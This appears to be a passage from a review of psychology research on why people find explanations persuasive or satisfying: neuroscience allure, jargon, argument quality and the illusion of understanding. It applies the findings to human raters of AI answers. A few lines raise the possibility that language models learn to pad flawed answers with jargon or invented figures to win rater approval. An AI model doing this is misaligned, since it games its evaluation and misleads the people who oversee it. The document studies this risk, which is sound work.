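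Clear writing could also help raters catch errors. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, readers are better able to examine an argument when it is easy to understand, so a motivated reader should spot a bad step more easily in clear prose than in muddled prose. Experiments with repeated trivia statements can't show which effect is larger, because a single statement contains no reasoning to examine.

### What made the strong arguments strong?

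Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by pretesting them. They called an argument strong if people responded mainly with favorable thoughts, and weak if people responded mainly with counterarguments. This looks circular, because if a strong argument is by definition one that people like when they think about it, we learn nothing new from finding that people who think about strong arguments are persuaded by them.

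The charge is fair against anyone who uses these experiments to explain what makes an argument good. It is less damaging to the claim about when arguments matter. The model predicts that the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments will shrink when the exam is ten years away, and the definition doesn't guarantee that result.

A more specific complaint is that the pretest picks out strong and weak arguments that differ in two ways at once. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports experimental evidence of this. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken distinguish an argument's *valence*, which is how desirable the promised consequence is, from its *strength*, which is how probable the consequence is. When they varied the two separately, texts that promised more desirable consequences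 were more persuasive. A student could therefore prefer the strong case for exams because higher test scores sound better than one friend's career, without checking whether exams would raise anyone's scores.

This limits what the experiments can show about explanation quality, which doesn't depend on how people react. The invented figures on open access would probably have passed Petty and colleagues' pretest as strong, since they were specific, numerical and apparently from the passage. People on the central route respond to how good the arguments seem on reflection. If reflection can't reveal the fault, a careful reader may accept a bad explanation as readily as a careless reader would, and with more confidence.

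### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson accept most of the findings but doubt that they require two processes. In their *unimodel*, people always draw conclusions in the same way, from whatever evidence they have. "The Carnegie Commission recommends the exam" supports the conclusion if one believes that commissions of experts are usually right. "Test scores rose elsewhere" supports it if one believes that what worked at other universities would work at Missouri. Both premises need a background belief to connect them to the conclusion. Who is speaking and what they say are different things, but Kruglanski and Thompson think persuasion works the same way in both cases.

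In the exam experiment, students with more at stake responded to the arguments and not to the source. But the students could take in the source at a glance, while the case for the exam took eight arguments to lay out. Effort and type of evidence varied together, so either could explain the result. If effort is what matters, a long, complicated account of the source's credentials should influence mainly motivated people, and a single short, obvious argument should influence almost everyone. Kruglanski and Thompson present new data that they find consistent with the unimodel.

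Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can reply that it already lets a source serve as an argument and already treats thought as a continuum. They can also argue that if opinions formed by one route last longer than those formed by the other, there is some reason to treat the routes as distinct. Someone who thinks persuasion involves a single process could say that more thought simply produces longer-lasting opinions.

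Under the unimodel, it is more useful to ask how hard a feature of an explanation is for raters to evaluate than whether it is part of the argument. An obvious contradiction in the second sentence may put off even a hurried rater. A false quotation from page 30 of the source will put off only raters who look it up, and checking it takes the same effort whether the quotation is called an argument or a cue.

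### A disputed replication

Some of the evidence for the elaboration likelihood model comes from *need for cognition*, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris took students who had scored in the top or bottom third on this measure and gave them either strong or weak arguments in favor of an exam. Argument quality affected the high scorers more, and the effect was large.

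Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments at many universities, repeated the need-for-cognition experiment with 2,365 participants. Participants still found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but their need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of that gap (p = .72). *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

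Petty and Cacioppo objected to the methods. The project had used only six items to measure need for cognition, which made the scores less reliable, and the overall gap between strong and weak arguments was far smaller than in 1983. If participants hardly noticed the difference in quality, need for cognition could not have increased its effect much. But need for cognition did not have more influence at the universities where quality had the largest effect.

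Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested some of the objections directly in 2017. The original pattern appeared under a revised procedure and not under the Many Labs 3 procedure, which seemed to show that the replication had failed because of its methods. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the original pattern, but with a much smaller effect. Their measure was

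f² = variance that the interaction explains / variance left unexplained

and it came to 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.056. The figure for the 1983 experiment works out at about 0.20, eight times as large. Ebersole and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the revised procedure did better than the one it was meant to correct (p = .135).

People who like thinking do seem to respond more to argument quality, but only slightly, and nobody has shown that poor methods explain the failure of Many Labs 3. The dispute was about a personality trait, so it doesn't settle what effect having something at stake has. Petty and colleagues varied the stakes by changing the date of the exam, but their experiment was about as small as the 1983 one, and its true effects are probably smaller than the published ones too.

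### Are people too trusting or too stubborn?

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue that people evolved *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mechanisms for screening what others tell them. Speakers often have interests that differ from their listeners', so a species that believed whatever it heard would be easy to exploit. People compare a claim with what they already believe and discount it if the two conflict, though a trustworthy source or a good argument can overcome this resistance. On this view, inattentive people don't accept whatever looks respectable by default, although the dual-process models can give that impression.

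Some of the best evidence comes from research on advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise. Trouche and colleagues, who include Mercier, measure the influence of the advice as

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

In studies of advice-taking, participants typically move only 20 to 30% of the way from their own estimate to an adviser's, even though moving further would often make them more accurate. For example, someone who first puts a country's life expectancy at 70 and then sees an estimate of 80 might move to 73. Participants move further when the adviser is an expert, and also when they can exchange arguments with the adviser. They seem to need good reasons to change their estimates, and to respond to such reasons when they get them.

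The exam experiment fits this view fairly well. Weak arguments from a high-school class did not persuade people on average, even when the exam was ten years away. Similarly, undisturbed pedestrians in Dolinski and Nawrat's study often questioned the empty reason.

But people can discount advice without weighing the reasons for it. Trouche and colleagues asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then reminded them of each answer and showed them another person's. On one question they secretly switched the labels, presenting the participant's own estimate as someone else's advice and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. Most people didn't notice. In this and three similar experiments, those who missed the switch still favored whichever number they thought was theirs. If they had been consulting the reasons behind their original estimate, they should have favored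 the supposed advice. Trouche and colleagues take this as support for a built-in caution towards other people's claims. It also means that this caution can depend on a surface cue, in this case the label on an estimate.

Vigilance may protect raters less than it protects people in advice experiments, because it works by comparing a claim with an existing opinion. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who had been unable to form an opinion beforehand took other people's estimates into account with little bias. A rater who reads the AI's answer before thinking about the question is in much the same position. Good arguments also make people less vigilant, so arguments that only appear good should do the same.

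### What the models predict for raters

If either dual-process model applies to AI answers, explanation quality should affect approval more when raters have more motivation and ability. An experimenter could test this by varying how much raters earn for a correct verdict, how much time they have, or how much they know about the subject. As these increase, the gap in approval between sound and faulty explanations of the same answer should widen, while the gaps between long and short or smooth and clumsy versions of the same reasoning should narrow.

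Paying raters to be accurate may do little if they lack the ability to check an argument. Wen and colleagues' raters had only three minutes, and a larger reward would not have helped anyone read a long passage much faster. Under Chaiken's model, a reward could even backfire, because raters who are anxious to be right but unable to check the argument might look harder for signs of expertise.

Raters who respond more to the quality of an explanation don't necessarily get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They should improve when wrong answers tend to come with explanations whose faults they can see. But when a wrong answer comes with invented evidence, the rater has to check the explanation against the source, not just think harder about it. If raters with ample time, good pay and relevant knowledge still approve as many of these answers as hurried raters do, inattention can't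 be the main reason they approve them.

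## Why do brain talk, jargon and equations make explanations more satisfying?

People often rate an explanation more highly when it includes technical detail that explains nothing, even though technical vocabulary makes explanations harder to read. Most of the research is on irrelevant facts about the brain in explanations of how people think or behave.

### The curse of knowledge

Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues began this line of research with *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described 18 findings from psychology and wrote four explanations of each. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when only 50% do.

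*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints four explanations of the curse of knowledge. The good one is that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is circular, because it roughly restates the finding: "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others". The other two add the same irrelevant neuroscience to these: "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry", which is involved in self-knowledge.

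Naming the circuitry doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know, because every mental process happens somewhere in the brain. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience added in these experiments mostly restated information from the description of the finding in neuroscientific terms.

Three groups rated how satisfying the explanations were: 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. It also made good explanations less satisfying to the experts. A single course did not protect the students, who were, if anything, more attracted to the neuroscience than the novices were.

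The study became a classic. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* called it a great paper but warned that findings have a seductive allure of their own when they confirm what people already believe. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out that the explanations with neuroscience were longer and that their wording hid the circularity. In the plain circular version, "because" came directly before a restatement of the finding, so the repetition was easy to spot. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduced the frontal lobe, and the restatement came in a separate sentence. People might have preferred that version for its length or wording rather than its neuroscience.

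### Length, prestige or the brain?

In four experiments with 385 American college students, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fixed the wording by putting the neuroscience in its own sentence at the end of each explanation. They also tried irrelevant sentences from other fields, to test whether any extra sentence, or any extra science, would have the same effect. In an explanation of the curse of knowledge, for example, students might read that self-knowledge engages a circuit in the frontal lobes, that it develops jointly in people from interdependent societies, or that it is linked to changes in the structure of DNA.

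The figures below are differences on a seven-point scale of explanation quality. Where there are several, they come from separate experiments.

| Irrelevant sentence | Compared with | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | No extra sentence | 0.88, 0.48 |
| Neuroscience | Social science | 0.31, 0.53, 0.29 |
| Neuroscience | Other natural science or mathematics | 0.33, 0.36 |
| Other natural science or mathematics | Social science | 0.20, −0.07 |
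| Social science | No extra sentence | 0.18 |

Good explanations scored between 0.54 and 0.80 points higher than circular ones. So in the first experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings more than replacing a circular explanation with a good one did.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, and so treat facts about it as explaining what the mind does. Length can't account for much of neuroscience's appeal, because the social-science sentences were about as long as the neuroscience ones and made no significant difference. Prestige doesn't explain it well either. The students admired the natural sciences much more than the social sciences, yet natural-science sentences had little or no advantage.

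This makes the students seem less foolish, since a brain circuit is more relevant than DNA to how people judge others' knowledge. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues accept that relevance is arguably part of an argument's quality. The students were still wrong to think that this particular fact about the brain explained anything.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested whether length explained the appeal of neuroscience by trimming the explanations that included it and padding those that didn't. Long explanations scored 0.22 points higher than short ones, and explanations with neuroscience scored 0.23 points higher than those without. The two effects were independent, so length works as a cue, as it did in the persuasion experiments, but doesn't explain the appeal of neuroscience. In another experiment, people responded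 about equally to technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" and to plain phrases such as "brain scans", so brain talk doesn't need to be technical to be appealing.

It is less clear whether brain talk makes people worse at telling good explanations from circular ones. In a 2008 study, it raised novices' ratings of circular explanations only, which narrowed the gap between their ratings of good and circular ones. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that it raised ratings of both kinds by about the same amount, so the gap didn't change. That would suggest that brain talk makes people more willing to accept both kinds of explanation, rather than worse at telling them apart.

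Weisberg and colleagues also had people choose between a good explanation and a circular one, or say that the two were equal.

| Which explanations mentioned the brain | People chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

When both explanations mentioned the brain, people could tell which was better at least as well as when neither mentioned it, so brain talk had not stopped them from noticing the difference in quality. It seems to have counted in favor of whichever explanation contained it. The effect came mainly from undergraduates, who were also more likely than online workers to cite the brain as a reason for their choice. One online worker dismissed the circular explanations as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

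A rater comparing two AI answers is in a similar position to these participants. Irrelevant technical detail may do little harm if both answers contain it, but it could lead the rater to choose the wrong answer if only that answer has it.

### A liking for smaller parts

People may like brain talk because they like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes, as scientists' explanations often do. Penn Arts & Sciences' *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science* quotes Weisberg's example that anyone explaining how a car works must at some point stop talking about the whole car. If this preference explains the appeal of brain talk, irrelevant chemistry should also make explanations in biology more satisfying.

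Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, ordered six fields from least to most basic: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They asked 259 people to rate explanations of findings from all six. Some people read explanations that stayed within the field, while others read versions that also included a fact from the next more basic field (or, in physics, from a smaller scale). Experts confirmed that these facts added nothing to the explanations, and the two versions differed in length by at most four words.

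One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that they see the other male as a rival and bob as a sign of aggression. The bad explanation was that the lizards are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The added chemistry was a statement that aggressive behavior goes with high levels of testosterone.

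On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with the lower-level fact averaged 1.26, compared with 1.04 for the others. The effect was clearest for psychology explanations that added neuroscience. It went in the same direction for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but wasn't statistically significant in any of them alone. In social science, explanations that added psychology scored lower (0.90) than those that didn't (1.13), which a preference for smaller parts wouldn't predict. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to accept explanations in terms of whole persons, perhaps because many of them think poorly of psychology as a science.

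The general preference hasn't replicated well. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered experiments with materials similar and sometimes identical to those of earlier studies, and found no effect. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists another failure, from a student replication project. This is weaker evidence, because participants did not clearly prefer good explanations to bad ones either (p = .062), although that effect was very large in the original. A study that doesn't detect such a large effect is unlikely to detect the subtler effect of an irrelevant fact.

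### Jargon and the gaps in an explanation

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) propose that people notice gaps in an explanation but assume that unfamiliar technical terms fill them. They tested this in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants.

One study compared explanations of several phenomena, including why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and the candy absorbs the energy and re-emits it as visible light.

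Adding jargon made circular explanations more satisfying by about 0.7 points. It made no detectable difference to complete explanations, or to minimal ones, which fell between circular and complete. When jargon replaced ordinary words rather than adding to them, it made minimal and complete explanations less satisfying. Jargon also tended to make both circular and complete explanations harder to understand. So people can find an explanation more satisfying even when they find it harder to understand.

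The gap account explains why jargon helps only circular explanations. People rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for more than half of the gain in satisfaction. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people could not have been learning anything from the words. The source's apparent expertise can't fully explain the gain, because jargon also made the source of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying.

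Brain talk may work in the same way. Plain words such as "brain scans" can suggest that a mechanism exists as easily as "fMRI" can, which would explain why Weisberg and colleagues found that technical vocabulary added nothing. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' finding that neuroscience also made good explanations more satisfying is harder to explain. Perhaps the good explanations still seemed incomplete. Someone told that people have trouble taking another's point of view may still wonder why, and mentioning a brain circuit can seem to answer that question.

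Equations can also impress people who don't understand them. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson (2012), who showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added to one abstract a sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense there. People tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract had the equation. Eriksson did not find this among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The equation apparently impressed people with little mathematical training even though they were used to reading research papers.

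### Pictures of brains

Claims that brain scans are especially persuasive to the public often rest on another experiment from the same period. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students short articles about fictional brain-imaging studies. One article argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. This is a bad argument because two activities can use the same region without either improving the other. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture, and rated how strongly they agreed that the scientific reasoning in each made sense.

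Students gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image. In a second experiment, they rated articles with a brain image slightly higher than articles with a colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain, but the difference was not quite significant by the usual two-sided test (p ≈ .07). In a third, 108 students read a real news article about using brain scans as lie detectors, and were more likely to agree with its conclusion if it came with a brain image. The three effects were small to medium (0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations).

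Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten more experiments with the same materials and almost 2,000 participants. When they pooled their results with the original data, a brain image raised agreement by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and they concluded that such images have little or no influence. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, came to a similar conclusion about the wider literature. They also pointed out that people *should* find a picture more persuasive if it gives them more information, so being persuaded by one wouldn't show that they had been seduced.

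These experiments tested whether a picture adds anything to an article that is already about neuroscience, so a picture might still help an explanation that doesn't mention the brain. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added a brain image to their irrelevant neuroscience sentences, ratings rose by only 0.05 points, while the sentences alone had raised them by 0.88. The appeal seems to come from the idea that the brain is responsible, which a sentence can convey without a picture.

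Brain images may have some effect when people can compare versions with and without them. In a 2013 experiment by Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, people who had already seen the material without a brain image rated the version with one about half a standard deviation higher. Those who saw the version with the image first did not rate it higher than the other version.

### Satisfaction without conviction

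Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis, which Väth and colleagues cite, gives the broadest estimate of the effect. It covers 60 experiments from 28 publications and includes only laypeople. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a normal curve, the typical person who was given the neuroscience gave a higher rating than about 60% of those who weren't.

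The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.22) to a large positive one (0.72). The true average may also be lower than 0.25, because small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published record.

The size of the effect varied considerably with what researchers measured. After Bennett and McLaughlin removed eight outlying results, the effect was 0.28 for satisfaction, perceived quality and people's sense of understanding, but only 0.09 for whether people found the material convincing. Mock jury studies gave mixed results, and several found no effect on verdicts.

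The difference between satisfaction and conviction is less certain than these averages suggest. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed it only after looking at the data, and 11 of the 18 results on convincingness came from McCabe and Castel's materials, which tested brain images. The low average for convincingness may partly reflect that pictures persuade weakly, rather than that brain talk in general fails to convince.

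Better evidence comes from a 2014 study by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, who measured several outcomes with the same material. Irrelevant neuroscience raised people's sense of understanding by 0.94 standard deviations and modestly raised their ratings of the article's quality. It did not make the article more convincing or change people's ability to spot a flaw in the research.

In many of these experiments, people had no reason to doubt the findings they saw explained. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told their students that all the findings came from solid research and that only the explanations varied in quality, and Hopkins and colleagues gave similar instructions. Their participants could therefore find a bad explanation satisfying without coming to believe anything false. A rater, however, has to decide whether the answer is right, and a preference for brain talk may affect that decision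 only weakly.

This bias could still matter when a rater compares two answers that seem equally likely to be right, because the rater might then choose the more satisfying one. The effect of neuroscience was also larger when the same people saw material with and without it (0.28) than when each person saw only one version (0.18). Developers who ask raters to compare pairs of answers may therefore pick up more of the bias than those who collect separate ratings.

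### Who is affected?

Väth and colleagues have used the curse-of-knowledge item in a course on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen since 2008. Each student, usually in the second or third year of a biology or biochemistry degree, rates one of the four explanations from −2 to 2. Over the years, 887 students gave these average ratings:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
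|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely changed ratings of the circular one. This is close to the pattern for experts in 2008, though most of these students were far from expert. The averages varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, more than many of the earlier experiments had.

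The classroom results come from one item, so Väth and colleagues followed them with a preregistered online study of all 18 items. They analysed ratings from 430 people, fewer than the 1,000 they had hoped for, ranging from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. People at every level of expertise preferred good explanations to circular ones, but not by much. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and circular explanations. The curse-of-knowledge item again got its highest ratings with a good explanation and no neuroscience, so the classroom pattern may be partly peculiar to that item.

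The effect of neuroscience on an explanation's ratings depended strongly on the rater's expertise (p < .001). In Väth and colleagues' model, which treats their six levels of expertise as evenly spaced, adding neuroscience raised ratings about as much as adding a genuine reason did among people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma. It had almost no benefit among people with a degree in natural science, and it lowered ratings among those with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field.

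Experts were less impressed by brain talk, but they were not clearly better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Some academics with years of experience gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. Väth and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor that found a larger advantage for experts, who gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Expertise seems to protect people only within their own field, since scientists in that study still responded to irrelevant detail from other sciences.

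A general ability to reason carefully gives little protection against the appeal of neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students logic problems and puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer. Students who did well on these were usually somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but adding neuroscience to an explanation swayed them about as much as it swayed the others.

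Reflection seems to help more with statements that have no clear meaning. In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences made from randomly chosen buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". People who scored lower on tests of reflection, verbal ability and numeracy were more likely to find such sentences profound. The experiments don't show what an empty explanation adds to a claim, because these sentences weren't explanations. But they suggest that careful thought might help here because a reader can discover that a sentence means nothing by trying to say what it means. The sentences about the frontal lobes, however, were meaningful and sounded like ordinary science, so readers could dismiss them only if they knew what would count as explaining the finding.

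This suggests that developers should have AI answers rated by people who know the subject, not just by people who are well educated or good at reasoning. A biologist who checks an answer about economics may be as easily impressed by its terminology as anyone else. Cruz and Lombrozo also raise the possibility that language models will learn which features people respond to and include jargon by default. If so, answers with gaps in their reasoning would benefit most, because those are the ones that jargon makes more satisfying.

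## Why do people think they understand explanations they could not reproduce?

People can overlook gaps in their own knowledge even when no jargon hides them. Someone who uses a zipper every day probably feels they know how it works until they try to say how the slider makes the teeth lock. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the mistaken belief that one understands how something works well enough to explain it. A rater with this illusion could find an AI's explanation clear but be unable to say how its steps lead to the answer.

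### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their understanding, put it to use, and then rate it again. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the steps:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
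2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, then rated their understanding of those items again.
4. They answered a question that they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and re-rated their earlier understanding in light of it. Then they rated how well they understood the item now.

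The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that the first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale. People were claiming a reasonable understanding, not expertise. After trying to explain, they rated their understanding lower. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate, based on two of the original studies, that ratings dropped by 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal curve, the typical first rating was higher than about 69% of the later ones.

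Rozenblit and Keil, quoted on the science blog Skeptophilia, found that warning people about the coming test made the drop in their self-rated understanding smaller but did not remove it. This suggests that, although people may have exaggerated at first to avoid looking foolish, exaggeration doesn't explain the whole drop.

The drop might also come partly from rating the same thing twice. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) point out that people often give lower ratings the second time even when nothing happens in between. They therefore included a control group in two of their three experiments, which copied out a text instead of explaining anything. They still found that trying to explain lowered ratings.

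### Why devices more than facts?

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms. They overrated their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities) and stories (such as movie plots) much less, and didn't overrate their knowledge of procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't explain the illusion. The result for stories is less secure, because *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found the illusion for familiar movie plots, though not for common procedures.

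Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed:

- People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen.
- They can name a device's main parts, and mistake this for knowing how the whole thing works.
- They find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete, because each part has a mechanism of its own.
- They seldom have to explain how things work, so they rarely find out that they can't.

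People can tell more easily whether they know a fact or a procedure than whether they understand an explanation. Someone who can't remember a capital city notices at once, and someone who can't cook pasta finds out when they try.

People may also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. "How does a ballpoint pen work?" could be about writing with one or about how the ink reaches the paper. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave some of their 83 undergraduates the original instructions and told others to rate their knowledge of a device's physical and mechanical workings. The clearer instructions shrank the drop in ratings by 0.6 standard deviations. They eliminated it for a manual air pump but only reduced it for a zipper.

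Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, lowered people's ratings of their own understanding without asking them to explain anything. They showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one worked. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average. Those who saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces, averaged 4.22. The gap appeared for 40 of the 41 devices.

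The pictures of parts may have shown people that the devices were more complicated than they had thought, and people may sensibly have lowered their ratings for that reason. Zemla and Corral therefore replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions in a second experiment. Students who answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than those who answered questions about functions, although nobody learned whether their answers were right. So how well people feel they understand something depends partly on what kind of understanding they have in mind.

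This confusion can't be the whole cause, because people also overrate their understanding of tides and earthquakes, which have no function. Rozenblit and Keil thought it played a small part. But raters could easily make a similar mistake by thinking they understand how an explanation works when they only know what it is supposed to establish. The rater who approved the open-access answer knew that the statistics were meant to support it, but would have found it much harder to explain how a gain to the British economy would leave publishers with more money.

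Researchers disagree on how much each cause matters. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overestimated their understanding more for topics they thought more desirable to understand, such as inflation, than for less desirable ones, such as the stock market. Their 2024 experiment, in which 262 students rated their understanding of historical events, did not reproduce this result.

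Gaviria and Corredor also cite a finding that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. This complicates the case for having experts rate AI answers, because experts may be less impressed by irrelevant detail but may also be too confident that they have understood an explanation in their own subject.

### What explaining exposes

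Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the devices people hadn't explained as well as for the one they had. In later experiments the effect extended to unrelated subjects, and people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual account of the drop is that people discover specific gaps when they try to explain something, but that should lower their ratings only for the thing they tried to explain.

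The Waterloo thesis proposes that when people fail to explain something, they see gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, also feel less knowledgeable about most other things. In support of this, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding more when their explanations fell further short of what they had claimed to understand, but this pattern held only for the item they had explained.

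A general feeling of ignorance might make raters more reluctant to approve any answer, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Finding a gap in a particular explanation could improve their ability to tell the difference, if explanations of wrong answers have more gaps to find.

Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people rated their understanding of political policies lower after explaining how a policy would work, but not after listing reasons for it. Asking raters to justify their verdicts might therefore do little to expose the illusion of understanding. The open-access rater did give a reason, saying that the statistics supported the answer.

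### Borrowed understanding

People can also feel that they understand something because someone else does. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), using reports of invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Each report said whether scientists understood the phenomenon yet, but none explained it. People rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they read that scientists understood it. The ratings were generally low, and Brown University (2016), where Sloman works, describes the effect as small but consistent.

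Sloman and Rabb argue that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's, and call the shared stock a *community of knowledge*. The effect disappeared when the reports said that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so people seem to count knowledge as partly theirs only if they could access it. This is partly reasonable, since for many purposes it is enough to know that one could look something up. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the same effect in China.

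In *You Understand, So I Understand*, Jones and Haga (2025) repeated the experiment with 291 online workers. Each worker read about humming stalactites and about desert rocks that melt in water, and scientists could explain only one of the two.

| Average score | Scientists understood | Scientists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding | 3.11 | 2.70 |
| Own ability to explain | 3.09 | 2.72 |
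| Belief that the phenomenon exists | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Having received an explanation | 3.21 | 2.54 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Their size is hard to judge because Jones and Haga reversed the scale for each person's second report before averaging, so the scores are not plain ratings from 1 to 5. Whether the report came from an academic journal or a local newspaper made no detectable difference to understanding or belief.

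The last row of the table is the most puzzling, because nobody received an explanation. Jones and Haga argue that people can't have mistaken the reports for explanations, or they would have given the same score in both cases. But only some of the reports said that scientists had thoroughly explained the phenomenon, and some people may have taken that statement for an explanation. If so, merely mentioning an explanation can have some of the effect of giving one.

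In a second study, 396 people considered an expert's scientific testimony in a mock court hearing. When the expert understood the science, people thought better of the science and the expert, and gave the testimony more weight. The effect was associated with how similar people felt to the expert. An AI model would presumably benefit less from a sense of similarity, but its explanations are always accessible, which was the condition that mattered to Sloman and Rabb's participants.

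### Explanations from AI

Rozenblit and Keil asked about things people already knew, so their main result doesn't show how people judge an explanation they have just read. Studies of teaching come closer to showing this. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which even scientifically accurate explainer videos led learners to overestimate their understanding. An experiment comparing a video with a text found no difference in how much people learned or thought they understood.

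Chromik and colleagues ran an early test with explanations of an AI system. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would default. Colors showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction, using *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction into parts:

predicted risk = average risk + sum of the contributions of each fact

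The average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. But the same fact can matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another, depending on their other circumstances, so a lender who has studied several cases may wrongly feel able to predict the rest.

Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

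| Average rating | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
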